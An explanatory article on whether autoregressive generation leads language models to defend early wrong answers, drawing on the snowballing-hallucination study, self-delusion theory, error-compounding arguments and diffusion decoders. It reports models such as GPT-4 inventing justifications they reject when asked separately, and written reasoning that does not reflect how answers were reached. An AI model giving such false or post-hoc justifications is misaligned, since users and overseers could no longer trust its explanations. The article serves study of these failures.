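# Does left-to-right generation make language models rationalize their early mistakes?

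## How models write text, and what rationalizing a mistake would mean

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by predicting it piece by piece. Most of these models write from left to right, and each new piece depends on everything before it. Researchers call this autoregressive generation. The model cannot change a piece once it has written it, so if the first words of an answer are wrong, everything after them has to follow on from the mistake. Models in that position sometimes give reasons for the wrong answer, including reasons they made up. Researchers disagree about whether the writing order causes this.

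*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of this behaviour. The researchers asked GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, whether 9677 is a prime number, which it is. GPT-4 answered "No" and explained that 13 × 745 = 9677, but the product is actually 9685. When the researchers asked separately whether 13 is a factor of 9677, GPT-4 correctly answered that it is not.

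### One token at a time

Models process text as tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. The network takes the text so far, called the context, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, called the next-token distribution. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example "So long and thanks for", after which "all" has a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. A program then picks a token, often by sampling, which means drawing one at random in proportion to the probabilities. It adds the token to the context, and the network runs again on the longer text, repeating until the text ends. In the example, once "all" has been added, "the" has a probability of 0.77.

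Suppose the network, given the question about 9677, assigns "No" a probability of 0.6 and "Yes" 0.4 (the numbers are invented), and the draw comes out "No". "No" is now part of the context, just as the user's question is, and nothing in the text shows that "Yes" had a 0.4 chance. The network must next predict what follows the question plus the word "No", which in most writing is an explanation of why the answer is no.

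The probability of a whole text is the product of these single steps, as *Diffusion Language Models* (2026) explains. For a text of $n$ tokens, $w_1$ to $w_n$, it is

$$P(w_1)\; P(w_2 \mid w_1)\; P(w_3 \mid w_1, w_2) \cdots P(w_n \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{n-1}),$$

where each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. Nothing in the formula forbids an apology after "No". How probable an apology is depends on what the model learned in training.

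Jurafsky and Martin describe several stages in training a language model. The model first learns to predict the next token across billions of tokens of text, much of it from the web. It then trains on instructions paired with suitable responses, and after that on pairs of responses in which people or another model marked one as better. Finally, reinforcement learning rewards it for correct answers to problems whose solutions can be checked, such as math problems.

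### Working first, and writing out of order

A model can also write out its working, called a chain of thought, before it answers. A reasoning model is trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long one. For 9677, the working might try each of the 25 primes up to 97 as a divisor, whereas a model that opens with "No" has to produce that word in a single pass through the network. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, prints two responses to a riddle about something dark that lives up high until it is ground. Without reasoning, a model answers "sugar cube" and then justifies it by saying that the cube is white but appears dark once it is in coffee. The reasoning model tries a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and settles on the coffee bean. It still writes its working from left to right, so a mistake in the third line of a chain of thought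 stays in the context like any other text.

Diffusion decoders don't have to generate tokens in a fixed order. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) describes one from Google DeepMind that starts from a canvas of random tokens. On each pass, the network reads the whole canvas in both directions and predicts a token for every position. The program keeps the high-confidence predictions and puts random tokens back in the other positions. The canvas typically settles after 12 to 16 passes. Another common kind starts from blanks and fills in a few on each pass. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues, 2026) points out that the standard form of this kind never revises a token it has filled in, so developers add remasking, which turns some tokens back into blanks. Long outputs are still generated partly in order.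 DiffusionGemma finishes a canvas of 256 tokens, appends it to the prompt and starts another. It can then no longer change the earlier canvas, just as a left-to-right model can't change the text it has already generated.

### What can follow a wrong "No"

Suppose the "No" is already there. The text can go on in at least four ways:

- The model defends the error. This is what GPT-4 did with 13 × 745.
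- The model drifts on from the error without arguing for it. If the user also wanted the sum of all the primes in a list, the model leaves 9677 out, gets the wrong total and never gives a reason for the omission.
- The model retracts the error. It might write that 13 × 744 is 9672 and 13 × 745 is 9685, that no other prime up to 97 divides the number either, and that its "No" was therefore wrong. The mistake stays visible, next to the correction.
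- The "No" turns into "Yes", and the finished text shows no trace of the change. This is silent revision.

DiffusionGemma can silently revise its output while writing, which a left-to-right model cannot do. Engels and colleagues asked it how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, with the answer placed before the reasoning. By the fourth pass, its leading prediction for the answer was 9. Over the next three passes, it filled in the reasoning and changed the answer to 8, which is correct. Someone who reads only the final canvas would not see the 9. A reasoning model's revisions are nearly as hidden if the product shows only the answer and not the chain of thought.

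Of the four continuations, defence is what people mean when they accuse a model of rationalizing. Post hoc rationalization means giving reasons for an answer already fixed, where those reasons did not produce it. Taken literally, this covers any explanation, good or bad, that a left-to-right model writes after its answer. If GPT-4 had answered "Yes" and then written a faultless proof, the proof would not have produced the "Yes" either. The 9677 case is a problem because the reason was false and the model rejected the same claim when it came up alone. "Defend" here describes what the text does, and does not imply that the model is proud or intends to deceive.

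### Three claims that often go together

People who worry about left-to-right generation tend to combine three claims, namely that errors lead to more errors, that models generate justifications for them, and that the writing order causes both. The evidence is different for each claim.

AI researcher Yann LeCun made the best-known argument about how errors accumulate. As *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) restates it, if each token has an independent chance $e$ of being wrong, then $n$ tokens are all correct with probability $(1-e)^n$. At a 1% error rate, 100 tokens are all correct only about 37% of the time. Because the chances are independent, a wrong token doesn't make later ones more likely to be wrong, and long texts fail more often only because they contain more tokens. Arbuzov and colleagues object that a small share of tokens, roughly 5% to 10%, accounts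 for most of the risk, and that models routinely correct themselves mid-text, which the formula doesn't allow for.

There is better evidence that errors spread. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) compares how often an unsupported claim follows another unsupported claim with how often one follows a supported claim. The ratio rises from 1.28 to 2.85 as the models get bigger. Part of that could reflect topics the model knows nothing about, where every claim is likely to be unsupported. But in responses that contain both kinds of claim, the ratio still rises from 1.08 to 1.71. So errors do seem to spread, and more so in larger models. However, one error can lead to another without the second being a defence of the first, as when a biography gives the wrong birthplace and then the wrong school.

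To show that a model is defending an earlier mistake, a researcher has to find later text that supports the mistake. The strongest evidence is a supporting claim that the model rejects when asked about it separately, as GPT-4 did with the claim that 13 is a factor of 9677.

The causal claim is the most ambitious, and people often overstate it. A model generating text left to right cannot change a token it has already written, but it can take back in its second sentence what it wrote in its first. Kuleshov and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that "mistakes are permanent" in left-to-right generation and that an early error cannot be corrected later. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) reports on models that continued from reasoning containing a planted mistake. Success rates fell sharply, but every model recovered some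 of the time, including models whose developers had not advertised any training in self-correction. One wrote "Wait a minute, let me double-check that". *Diffusion Language Models* more carefully states that the order makes it "difficult to revisit earlier predictions". How difficult this is, and whether the order causes the difficulty at all, are empirical questions.

### Rival causes, and how to tell them apart

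An alternative explanation is the training data. Zhang and colleagues suspect that models defend errors because training teaches them to continue a text consistently. Published writing presumably strengthens this tendency, since authors remove most of their mistakes before publication. The training data therefore contains many answers followed by support and few followed by a retraction. If this explanation is right, changing the training examples while keeping left-to-right generation should make retractions more common. It would also predict that a decoder that can change its tokens, but hasn't been trained to spot wrong ones, leaves errors in place. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports roughly that. Ordinary masked diffusion models do not reliably repair a draft, because their training scores them only on the masked tokens and gives them no direct signal about whether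 a visible token is wrong.

Another possible explanation is that the model does too little computation before it answers. Testing whether 9677 is prime takes many steps, but the model produces the word "No" in one pass. If this matters, letting the model work first should remove many of the wrong answers, with the biggest gains on questions that need several steps. Too little computation explains the wrong "No" much better than it explains the false defence, 13 × 745, since GPT-4 could check the factor when someone asked. It could still contribute to the defence, because no true factorization would support the "No", so the model would have to notice the problem before it started the sentence promising one.

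The model may also settle on its answer before it writes anything. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, trained simple classifiers on models' internal activity at the last token before the written reasoning began. The classifiers predicted the eventual answer very well on factual and social questions, and less well on logic problems, where the models needed the written reasoning to get the answer right. When the researchers pushed that activity towards the opposite answer, the models often switched answers and sometimes invented a premise to match, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, found something similar in reasoning models that were deciding whether to use a software tool. On this account, the same hidden state produces both the written "No" and the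 false factorization, so the first does not cause the second.

A simple experiment would help separate that account from one in which the written answer causes the rationalization. An experimenter could keep the question about 9677 but replace the model's "No" with a "Yes" that it did not choose. If the model then argues that 9677 is prime, the text in the context is steering its explanation. If it returns to "No", the earlier internal choice has the stronger influence. Mixed results are likely, since both influences could operate in the same model.

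Ideally, a test of whether the writing order itself matters would compare two models with the same training data and the same computation, only one of which can change earlier tokens. If that model defended its mistakes less, this would be evidence that the order matters. The real comparisons are less controlled. Google DeepMind built DiffusionGemma from a left-to-right model, Gemma 4, so the two are a fairly close pair, but the conversion changed the training as well as the order. A model that can revise may also fail to do so. Engels and colleagues saw DiffusionGemma lock in an early wrong answer before its reasoning had settled. *Revise, Don't Freeze* (2026) suggests a way diffusion could even make the problem worse. When a decoder reads in both directions, the surrounding text can change to fit a wrong token and then raise the model's confidence in it. This can't happen in a left-to-right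 model, because later text cannot affect how confident the model was in a token it has already written. The evidence for this mechanism is indirect so far, but if it is real, a model that answers "No" about 9677 could become more confident in that answer because of the factorization it invented to fit it.

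## Theory: how a guess can become a premise

The chain rule, which expresses the probability of a text as a product with one factor per token, allows for retraction. *How Generative Models Generate* (2026) notes that the rule holds for any joint distribution. As Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) explain in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, this means that for any collection of texts, some next-token predictor sampled from left to right would produce the same texts in the same proportions. This is true even if the writers planned the ending first or rewrote the opening several times. If one text in twenty contains a retraction, one in twenty of the predictor's samples will too.

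The chain rule guarantees that a suitable predictor exists, so left-to-right order doesn't forbid retraction. But training may not find that predictor, and a network may not be able to compute its probabilities in reasonable time. The chain rule also concerns only how the texts are distributed, not whether they are true. Human authors often know things that never appear on the page, and a model can match their writing perfectly without having that information. The strongest theoretical argument that something still goes wrong starts from this gap between what authors know and what they write.

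### The prize and the frog

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the argument with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. The prize's location, $\theta$, is 1 or 2 with equal probability. An expert who knows $\theta$ always opens the right box. A model learns from records of these games, which show which box the expert opened, $a$, and what was inside, but not what the expert knew.

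As a spectator, the model does well. Before the expert moves, it gives each box a probability of 1/2. Once the expert opens box 1, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\theta=1 \mid a=1) = \frac{P(a=1 \mid \theta=1)\,P(\theta=1)}{\sum_{\theta'} P(a=1 \mid \theta')\,P(\theta')} = \frac{1 \cdot \tfrac12}{1 \cdot \tfrac12 + 0 \cdot \tfrac12} = 1.$$

The model correctly predicts a prize, because the expert would not have opened box 1 otherwise.

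Now the model has to choose a box itself. It can't observe $\theta$, so it samples from its prediction of the expert's move, which gives each box probability 1/2. Suppose it samples box 1. If it processes this choice exactly as it processed the expert's, it again predicts the prize with certainty. It would do the same after sampling box 2, but half the time the box it picks contains the frog.

The error lies in the factor $P(a \mid \theta)$, which describes how the expert's choice depends on the prize. The coin toss doesn't depend on the prize at all. Researchers who study causation mark this difference by writing $\text{do}(a)$ for an action that someone imposes from outside, in place of one that arose in the usual way. With an imposed action, a term $Q(a)$ that is the same for every $\theta$ replaces $P(a \mid \theta)$, and it cancels:

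$$P(\theta \mid \text{do}(a)) = \frac{Q(a)\,P(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} Q(a)\,P(\theta')} = P(\theta) = \tfrac12.$$

The model should therefore stay at 1/2 until it sees what is in the box. It can learn from the results of its action, but not from the fact that it took the action. Ortega and colleagues use the term "self-delusion" for the mistake of treating one's own action as evidence.

This can happen even when the expert makes mistakes. Ortega and colleagues also simulated a gambling game with five levers, in which the best lever pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert pulls the best lever with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. They ran the imitating model for twenty rounds, three times with each kind of update. All three runs ended on the best lever when the model treated its own pulls as interventions, but only one did when it treated them as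 evidence. In one of the other two runs, the model pulled lever 3 in nineteen of the twenty rounds and won five times, about as often as expected from a lever with a 25% chance of paying out.

Three runs are only an illustration, but the game's probabilities explain why the model kept choosing lever 3 after losing. Lever 3 is three times as likely to lose if lever 1 is best than if lever 3 is, so a loss should count against lever 3. But an expert who knows which lever is best is six times as likely to pull lever 3 if it is the best one than if lever 1 is. A model that counts both the loss and the pull as evidence therefore doubles its odds for lever 3 over lever 1 after every loss.

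### The same mistake in text

In text, $\theta$ can be any information the writer had and the model lacks. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that lacks the name of a research paper's author and guesses "Maxwell". The model then predicts the next token from a context that names Maxwell as the author. In the training data, people who named an author mostly knew who it was, so the model continues as though Maxwell wrote the paper.

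The 9677 example can be put in numbers, all of them invented. Imagine a large batch of four-digit numbers, half of them prime, that a model cannot tell apart in the time it has before answering. It gives "No, this is not prime" a probability of 0.5. The authors it learned from were right 90% of the time. The model samples "No" and reads it as one of those authors' answers, so its probability that the number is not prime becomes

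$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.5}{0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.5} = 0.9.$$

The probability should still be 0.5, because the "No" came from a random draw. The more reliable the authors are, the more the model's probability jumps. If they were right 99% of the time, it would rise to 0.99. Training that steers a model towards expert-sounding text could therefore make the delusion worse, unless it also teaches the model how often its own guesses are wrong.

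The jump matters most when the model later encounters contrary evidence. Suppose it does a rough check and gets a result that is four times as likely for a prime as for a non-prime. The probability of "not prime" falls to 0.2 if it started at 0.5, so the model should retract its "No". It falls only to about 0.69 if it started at 0.9, so the model keeps its answer.

This is compatible with the chain rule, because a model's texts can have the same statistics as the authors' texts while far more of them are false. Suppose the authors start out wrong in 10% of texts, and retract half of their wrong answers and none of their right ones. Then 5% of their texts contain a retraction and 5% stay wrong. A model that learns nothing new while writing will also retract in 5% of its texts. If half of its answers are wrong to begin with, at least 45% of its texts stay wrong.

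Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be small when the context largely reveals the hidden information, and large when the context is ambiguous and the model can't gather more information. In the 9677 case, nothing is strictly hidden, because the question contains the number and the number determines the answer. An ideal reasoner would therefore treat a "No" after that question as the author's mistake. The argument applies only because working out the answer takes effort, so a model that hasn't done the work is in the same position as one that was never told the answer.

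Earlier tokens are also evidence about what kind of author is writing, and Douglas and colleagues show that this can mislead a model. In their example, a player picks a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, a heart on the first turn wins half the time whatever follows, and anything else loses. Among players who choose at random, two-thirds of the winners started with a heart. A model that imitates winners therefore tends to start with a heart, although three diamonds would guarantee a win, because it predicts the first move as if the later moves will be as careless as those in the data. By the same reasoning, an obvious blunder early in a text could suggest a careless author and make further blunders more probable, which would be self-conditioning on errors without any defence of the first one.

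### Training a model on its own guesses

More training data of the same kind doesn't fix self-delusion, because the model already predicts the experts correctly. Its mistake is applying those predictions to itself. Ortega and colleagues propose letting the model act and then having the expert, who knows $\theta$, show what the right action would have been. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (2022) describes the same remedy in terms of DAgger, an older method that asks an expert for the right move in whatever situations the learner gets into. Recorded demonstrations aren't enough, since they show only what experts did after their own choices.

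Douglas and colleagues found that ordinary feedback about success can fix the problem without an expert. They tested a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on a padlock game with fifteen switches, one for each digit of the code. Ten digits never changed, and the other five were random in each game. The training games came from experts who knew the whole code, so the lock always opened when they finished. The model could learn the ten fixed digits but had to guess the rest, and after guessing it predicted that the lock would open.

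The researchers then had the model play, relabelled the games in which it missed the code as failures, and trained it further on those games. They measured delusion as the statistical distance between the model's prediction of whether the lock had opened and the true probability. Delusion fell from 1.386 to 0.177, while the share of games in which the model found the code hardly changed, from 16.3% to 17.1%. So without getting better at guessing, the model got much better at predicting whether a guess had worked, which a writer must be able to do to retract a wrong one.

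A three-layer network operating switches is very different from a language model generating a justification for a false factorization, and Douglas and colleagues leave tests on full-scale models to later work. They do note that companies often train a model on its own outputs when turning it from a raw predictor into an assistant. Like the padlock experiment, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers uses the model's own attempts and a label for whether each one succeeded. If the theory carries over, models trained that way should rely less on their earlier statements than models trained only to imitate text.

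### Exposure bias and compounding errors

An older worry about left-to-right generation, unrelated to hidden knowledge, is that errors may compound. During training, the network predicts each token from real text, a practice called teacher forcing. When it generates, it predicts from its own output. After one odd token, it is continuing a text unlike those it trained on, so its predictions may get worse and make the text odder still. Researchers call this mismatch between training and generation exposure bias. Arbuzov and colleagues credit a 2015 paper by Samy Bengio and colleagues with formalizing it.

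Exposure bias and self-delusion can look the same in a model's output, since in both an early error leads to later ones. But exposure bias shrinks as the model gets better at continuing flawed text, and a perfect predictor wouldn't have it. Ortega and colleagues stress that self-delusion, by contrast, persists however powerful the model is and however much data it has, as long as something relevant stays hidden from the model.

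LeCun's formula, $(1-e)^n$, predicts that the chance of an error-free text falls exponentially with its length, $n$. On a slide from March 2024, LeCun (2024) defined $e$ as the probability that a token "takes us outside of the set of correct answers" and concluded that the problem was "not fixable (without a major redesign)". Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, calculates that the chance of an error-free text halves about every 70 tokens at a 1% error rate, and about every 700 at 0.1%. When LeCun repeated the argument in September 2025, his slide included the words "assuming independence of errors", according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

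Besides independence, Miranda identifies two other assumptions, that the error rate is the same at every position and that no error can be repaired. The last matters most for retraction, and LeCun's definition of $e$ partly hides it. Whether a wrong "No" takes a text outside the set of correct answers depends on what counts as correct. If "No. Wait, that's wrong, 9677 is prime" counts, a text that begins with the wrong "No" can still be correct.

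### What recovery changes

Miranda suggests replacing the formula with a chain that has two states, on track and off track. At each step, a text that is on track goes off with probability $e$, and a text that is off track comes back with probability $r$. In the long run, the flows in the two directions balance. If $x$ is the share of time spent off track, then $e(1-x) = rx$, so

$$x = \frac{e}{e+r}.$$

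With $e = 0.01$ and $r = 0.09$, that is 10%. A text that starts on track has a 90% chance of being on track at token 100, and also at token 10,000. Under LeCun's formula, the chance at token 10,000 is practically zero.

Recovery makes the text more likely to end up correct, but the probability that a 100-token text never contains an error is still 37%, because a repair can only come after an error. When $r = 0.09$, an error lasts about 11 tokens on average, and anyone who reads or acts on the text during that stretch is misled.

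The result is very sensitive to $r$. If $r$ is 0.01, the text is in error half the time, and if it is 0.001, about 91% of the time. LeCun's formula is the case where $r$ is zero. A model that defends its mistakes has a low $r$. Self-delusion is one reason to expect a low $r$, since each supporting sentence the model writes can count as more evidence for the claim. In that case $r$ would also fall the longer an error stood, which the two-state chain doesn't capture. Miranda proposes using systems where a program checks each step to test whether the chain or LeCun's formula better fits how success falls with length, but reports no results.

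Work from 2026 hasn't settled the question, because the conclusions largely follow from what each theoretical model assumes about repair. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, proves that the chance of an acceptable output falls exponentially with length when every step carries at least some minimum risk of error. The proof assumes that adding tokens never brings a text closer to the correct one, so it takes for granted that later tokens can't undo an earlier mistake, which is the point in dispute. Majumdar also shows that the decay slows if a checker inspects the text at intervals and replaces faulty passages. He expects checking to help most with code, where many errors show up close to where they occur, and least with poetry, where a line's quality can depend on lines not yet written.

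Dependence between errors can also make outputs less reliable than independence would predict. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) sketches a model in which each earlier error raises the chance of another. If $\bar q$ is the error rate with no earlier errors and $c$ measures how strongly past errors raise it, the error rate at step $t$ is roughly $\bar q(1+c)^{t-1}$. With $\bar q = 0.01$ and $c = 0.05$ (invented values), it reaches about 11% by step 50. The paper offers this as an intuition and doesn't estimate $c$ from data. The formula also doesn't account for the model correcting its errors, and it breaks down once the predicted rates approach 1.

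Arbuzov and colleagues turn their point about a small share of risky tokens into a formula with a gentler decline, where $k$ counts the key tokens, such as factual claims and logical turns:

$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^k\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}.$$

Sorting the tokens this way does little by itself to improve the chance of an error-free text. If a 100-token text has one expected error, the chance of no errors is 37% when the risk is spread evenly and about 35% when nine key tokens carry all of it. The improvement comes from a further hypothesis that $k$ grows more slowly than $n$ and may stop growing, so a text ten times as long has fewer than ten times as many risky decisions. Arbuzov and colleagues describe their account as a synthesis and acknowledge that nobody has measured $k$ and the two error rates together on a single benchmark.

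Their rebuttal also describes the behaviour at issue. They suggest that most slips are harmless, but that an error on a key token changes the course of the text, and the tokens that follow fit the wrong commitment. The "No" about 9677 is such a token. On this account, a model could stay reliable over thousands of words and still argue fluently for the one decision it got wrong.

The formula may also measure the wrong thing. Bachmann and Nagarajan's version gives the probability of reproducing a single reference answer token for token, but most questions have many good answers. A commenter on the forum post *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* makes a similar point, that text can drift away from the model's training data and still be coherent and true. Bachmann and Nagarajan add that even where errors compound, the model may have learned to predict each step well. A program around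 it could then check the output, go back to where it went wrong and try another continuation.

### Why answering first forces a guess

These formulas don't explain why the first word should be a guess. Part of the reason is that a transformer passes its input through a stack of layers, the same number for every question, and each layer works on the output of the one below. A layer can do many computations in parallel, but the number of layers limits how many steps can be done in sequence.

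Some problems need more sequential steps than one pass can perform. One example is finding the result of starting from 27 and applying the rule "halve the number if it is even, otherwise triple it and add one" 60 times. Each round depends on the result of the last, so a long enough run won't fit into one pass unless the network has memorized the sequence or learned a shortcut. If the model writes down the intermediate numbers, each one becomes input to the next pass, and the number of sequential steps can grow with the length of the text. A model that must give the answer first has to produce its most important token before the working that would support it. The best it can do is assign sensible probabilities to the possible answers and sample one.

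The primality of 9677 is a less clear-cut case. The 25 trial divisions don't depend on one another, so a large enough network could in principle do them in parallel in one pass, though a particular model may not have learned to. The reason a model fails to compute the answer doesn't matter for self-delusion. The number is in the prompt, but if the pass doesn't extract the answer, sampling still produces one, and the following text builds on it.

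Planning ahead is also difficult, because to choose the opening most likely to lead to a correct ending, a model would have to take into account all the ways the text could continue. *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025) notes that the naive method runs the network separately for every path, so the number of runs grows exponentially with distance. Just two plausible tokens at each of 20 positions give about a million paths. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) makes the general point that next-token probabilities can be easy to compute even when imposing a condition on the whole text is hard. The chain rule still holds, but the probabilities it requires may take too much computation to work out before the first word.

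A model can produce a poor first token even when its network has the capacity for a better one. Bachmann and Nagarajan built a puzzle in which several paths lead out from a central point and only one reaches the goal. The model sees the whole map and must write the route from the centre outwards. The easy solution is to trace the route back from the goal and reverse it, yet both a transformer and Mamba, a different type of network, failed to learn this. The cause was teacher forcing, which meant that the model always saw the correct route so far during training. It could therefore get every later step right by looking up the one connection leading onwards. Only the first step required finding the goal, and once the model had learned the shortcut for the rest, too little training signal remained to teach it that step. When it generated a route by itself, it guessed the first step and followed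 that path correctly, even if it led to the wrong place. Training the model to predict several tokens at once, without showing it the earlier part of the answer, fixed the problem in some settings.

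## Mistakes that models make on their own, in tests and in use

A model that has to answer a question before it can work the answer out will sometimes guess wrong, and in theory it may then continue as if the guess were correct. Zhang and colleagues designed a test of this in 2023, and the exchange about 9677 comes from that test. They wanted questions that people usually answer with "yes" or "no" before explaining, and that take more sequential steps than a model can perform in one pass.

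The researchers wrote three sets of 500 questions. One set asked whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 is prime. Another asked whether any US senator had both represented a certain state and attended a certain college. The third listed 12 one-way flights among 14 cities and asked whether a traveller could get from one city to another. They put the questions to GPT-4 and to ChatGPT, which then ran on the older GPT-3.5. The first token was "Yes" or "No" in 95.7% of GPT-4's answers and 98.4% of ChatGPT's. GPT-4 got 83% of the questions wrong and ChatGPT 60%, and every wrong answer came with a justification.

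The researchers then asked the same model, in a new conversation, about the claims each justification rested on. GPT-4 had written, for instance, that 10733 is 3 × 3577, and that John P. Hale was a New Hampshire senator who had attended the University of Pennsylvania. In the new conversations, it answered that 10733 is not divisible by 3 and that Hale went to Bowdoin College. On average across the three sets, GPT-4 rejected 87% of its own false claims and ChatGPT rejected 67%.

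| Questions | Model | Wrong answers out of 500 | False support rejected when asked separately | Wrong answers with "Let's think step by step" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primes | GPT-4 | 374 | 93% | 37 |
| Primes | ChatGPT | 339 | 37% | 2 |
| Senators | GPT-4 | 435 | 74% | 0 |
| Senators | ChatGPT | 153 | 69% | 0 |
| Flights | GPT-4 | 442 | 94% | 21 |
| Flights | ChatGPT | 410 | 97% | 139 |

ChatGPT's average combines very different results. The model rejected nearly all the flights it had invented, but accepted most of its false factors a second time. Those repeated mistakes are not snowballing, because the model makes them with or without the earlier answer. GPT-4 shows snowballing in all three sets. In a few cases, it also admitted its mistake partway through the answer and revised it.

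### One right answer per set

Every number in the prime set is prime, and the correct answer to every senator and flight question is "no". The researchers chose these questions so that a wrong answer would need a specific claim to support it, which they could then check. Because the correct answer is the same throughout each set, the error rates are a poor guide to how well the models handle such questions in general. Only about 11% of the whole numbers between 1,000 and 20,000 are prime, so a model that can't work out whether a number is prime is most likely to be right if it answers "no", but that answer is wrong for every number in the prime set.

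GPT-4 gave the wrong answer the highest probability on most of these questions, so unlucky sampling doesn't explain the errors. In the main experiment, the program always took the model's most probable token, and when the researchers let it sample more randomly, GPT-4's error rate changed by less than two percentage points.

Including composite numbers in the set would have shown whether GPT-4 also gives false factors after correct answers. For example, it might have correctly said that 9671 is not prime but factored it as 7 × 1381 instead of 19 × 509. If false factors were as common after correct answers as after wrong ones, that would suggest that GPT-4 is bad at factoring and that justifying an earlier mistake explains little.

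Checking a claim is also easier than coming up with one. To answer the follow-up question, the model only has to test one division, with the candidate factor already in the prompt. And since a prime has no factors other than 1 and itself, the right answer to every follow-up question about a factor was "No", so a model that said "No" to any question about divisibility would have scored perfectly. The senator questions give some reassurance that GPT-4 wasn't just saying "No", because it accepted the true half of its claim about Hale, that he represented New Hampshire, and rejected only the false half. The 87% therefore shows that GPT-4 could spot most of its false claims when a question pointed to them, but not whether it was drawing on the same knowledge while it wrote the justification.

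### Letting the model work first

When the researchers added "Let's think step by step" to each question, GPT-4's average error rate fell from 83.4% to 3.9%, and ChatGPT's from 60.1% to 9.4%. No other change they tried reduced errors nearly as much. This is what one would expect if too little computation causes the wrong answers.

However, the instruction both moves the answer to the end and gives the model hundreds of extra passes through the network before it has to answer. A test of order alone would hold the amount of computation fixed. Every question in a set also has the same right answer, so a prompt that merely made the models more reluctant to say that a senator or a route exists would also produce 500 correct "No"s. Zhang and colleagues noticed that some of the correct answers followed from invalid reasoning, so the models probably solved the problem less often than the new error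 rates suggest.

GPT-4 still made 58 mistakes in 1,500 questions, and in 55 of them it rejected the false claim when asked separately. The researchers report this as a snowballing rate of about 95% of the remaining mistakes, but the number of snowballed answers had fallen from 1,086 to 55. The false claims also played a different role. In one answer, ChatGPT wrote that a traveller in city E had three onward flights, when there were only two, and then sent the traveller on the flight that didn't exist. ChatGPT hadn't yet given an answer that it could be justifying, so this was a mistake in its working that it then built on.

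### Long answers about facts

Yes/no puzzles are an unusual kind of text. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Kushal Chakrabarti tested open models from the Qwen3, OLMo-3 and Llama 3 families on longer factual writing, with reasoning modes off. Claude, Anthropic's model, split each answer into single claims, searched the web for each one and labelled it supported or unsupported. Nobody has yet checked a sample of those labels by hand. A separate measure, based on how far each model's probabilities differed from a larger model's, agreed moderately well with the labels, scoring about 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

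Chakrabarti's ratios of 1.08 to 1.71 for how errors spread come from four Qwen3 models. The table shows the underlying rates, from answers that contain both kinds of claim. Model sizes are in billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and the odds ratios in the last column are calculated from the rounded rates.

| Model size | Unsupported after a supported claim | Unsupported after an unsupported claim | Ratio of the rates | Ratio of the odds |
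|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 74% | 80% | 1.08 | 1.4 |
| 1.7 | 48% | 68% | 1.40 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 39% | 60% | 1.54 | 2.3 |
| 8 | 29% | 50% | 1.71 | 2.4 |

The comparison measures something broader than snowballing as Zhang and colleagues defined it, since nobody asked the Qwen3 models whether they would reject the later claims when shown them separately. It is closer to self-conditioning on errors, but false claims could also cluster because some parts of an answer are harder than others, even in answers that contain both kinds of claim. For example, a model may know about a scientist's discoveries but nothing about the scientist's childhood. It could then make three false claims about the childhood in a row even if none of them influenced the others.

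### Do bigger models snowball faster?

Chakrabarti's headline finding is that a preceding false claim affects larger models more. The rate of false claims after a false claim, divided by the rate after a supported one, does rise with model size, but part of the rise comes from a limit on the smallest model's ratio. That model gets 74% of claims wrong even after a supported one, and since no rate can exceed 100%, its ratio can't exceed 1.35. Odds, the chance that a claim is false divided by the chance that it is true, have no such limit. Measured in odds, the effect of a preceding false claim grows between the 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameter models and then hardly changes. The larger models are also less likely to write a false claim after either kind of claim, and the 8 billion parameter model is wrong less often after a false claim than the smallest model is after a supported one.

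Something similar happens with Chakrabarti's other measure, the rise in error rate from the start to the end of an answer. On LongFact++, a set of prompts asking for long factual answers, the fitted error rate rises from 63% to about 72% for the 0.6-billion-parameter model and from 11% to about 28% for the 32-billion-parameter model. The larger model deteriorates more, by 17 points instead of 9, or by 153% instead of 14% in relative terms. But it is far more accurate throughout, and its last claims are much more reliable than the smaller model's first ones. Over whole answers, 75% of its claims were supported, compared with 37% of the smaller model's.

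The paper's most striking number, a 39-fold growth in deterioration, comes from comparing biographies written by two models. As a biography goes on, the error rate rises by 5.8% in relative terms for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and by 230% for the 32-billion-parameter model. But the smaller model starts out wrong 90% of the time, so its rate could not have risen by more than 11%. The larger model's rate rises from about 14% to about 45%, which is a serious decline in accuracy even without the comparison. Someone who read only the opening of one of its biographies would greatly overestimate the accuracy of the rest.

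The fitted model also gives the change in odds, which again avoids the ceiling. From the start to the end of a LongFact++ answer, the odds of a false claim multiply by about 1.5 in the smallest model, 2.7 in the 4-billion-parameter model, 2.2 in the 14-billion and 3.1 in the 32-billion. Larger models therefore tend to deteriorate more, though not at every step up in size, and by far less than a factor of 39.

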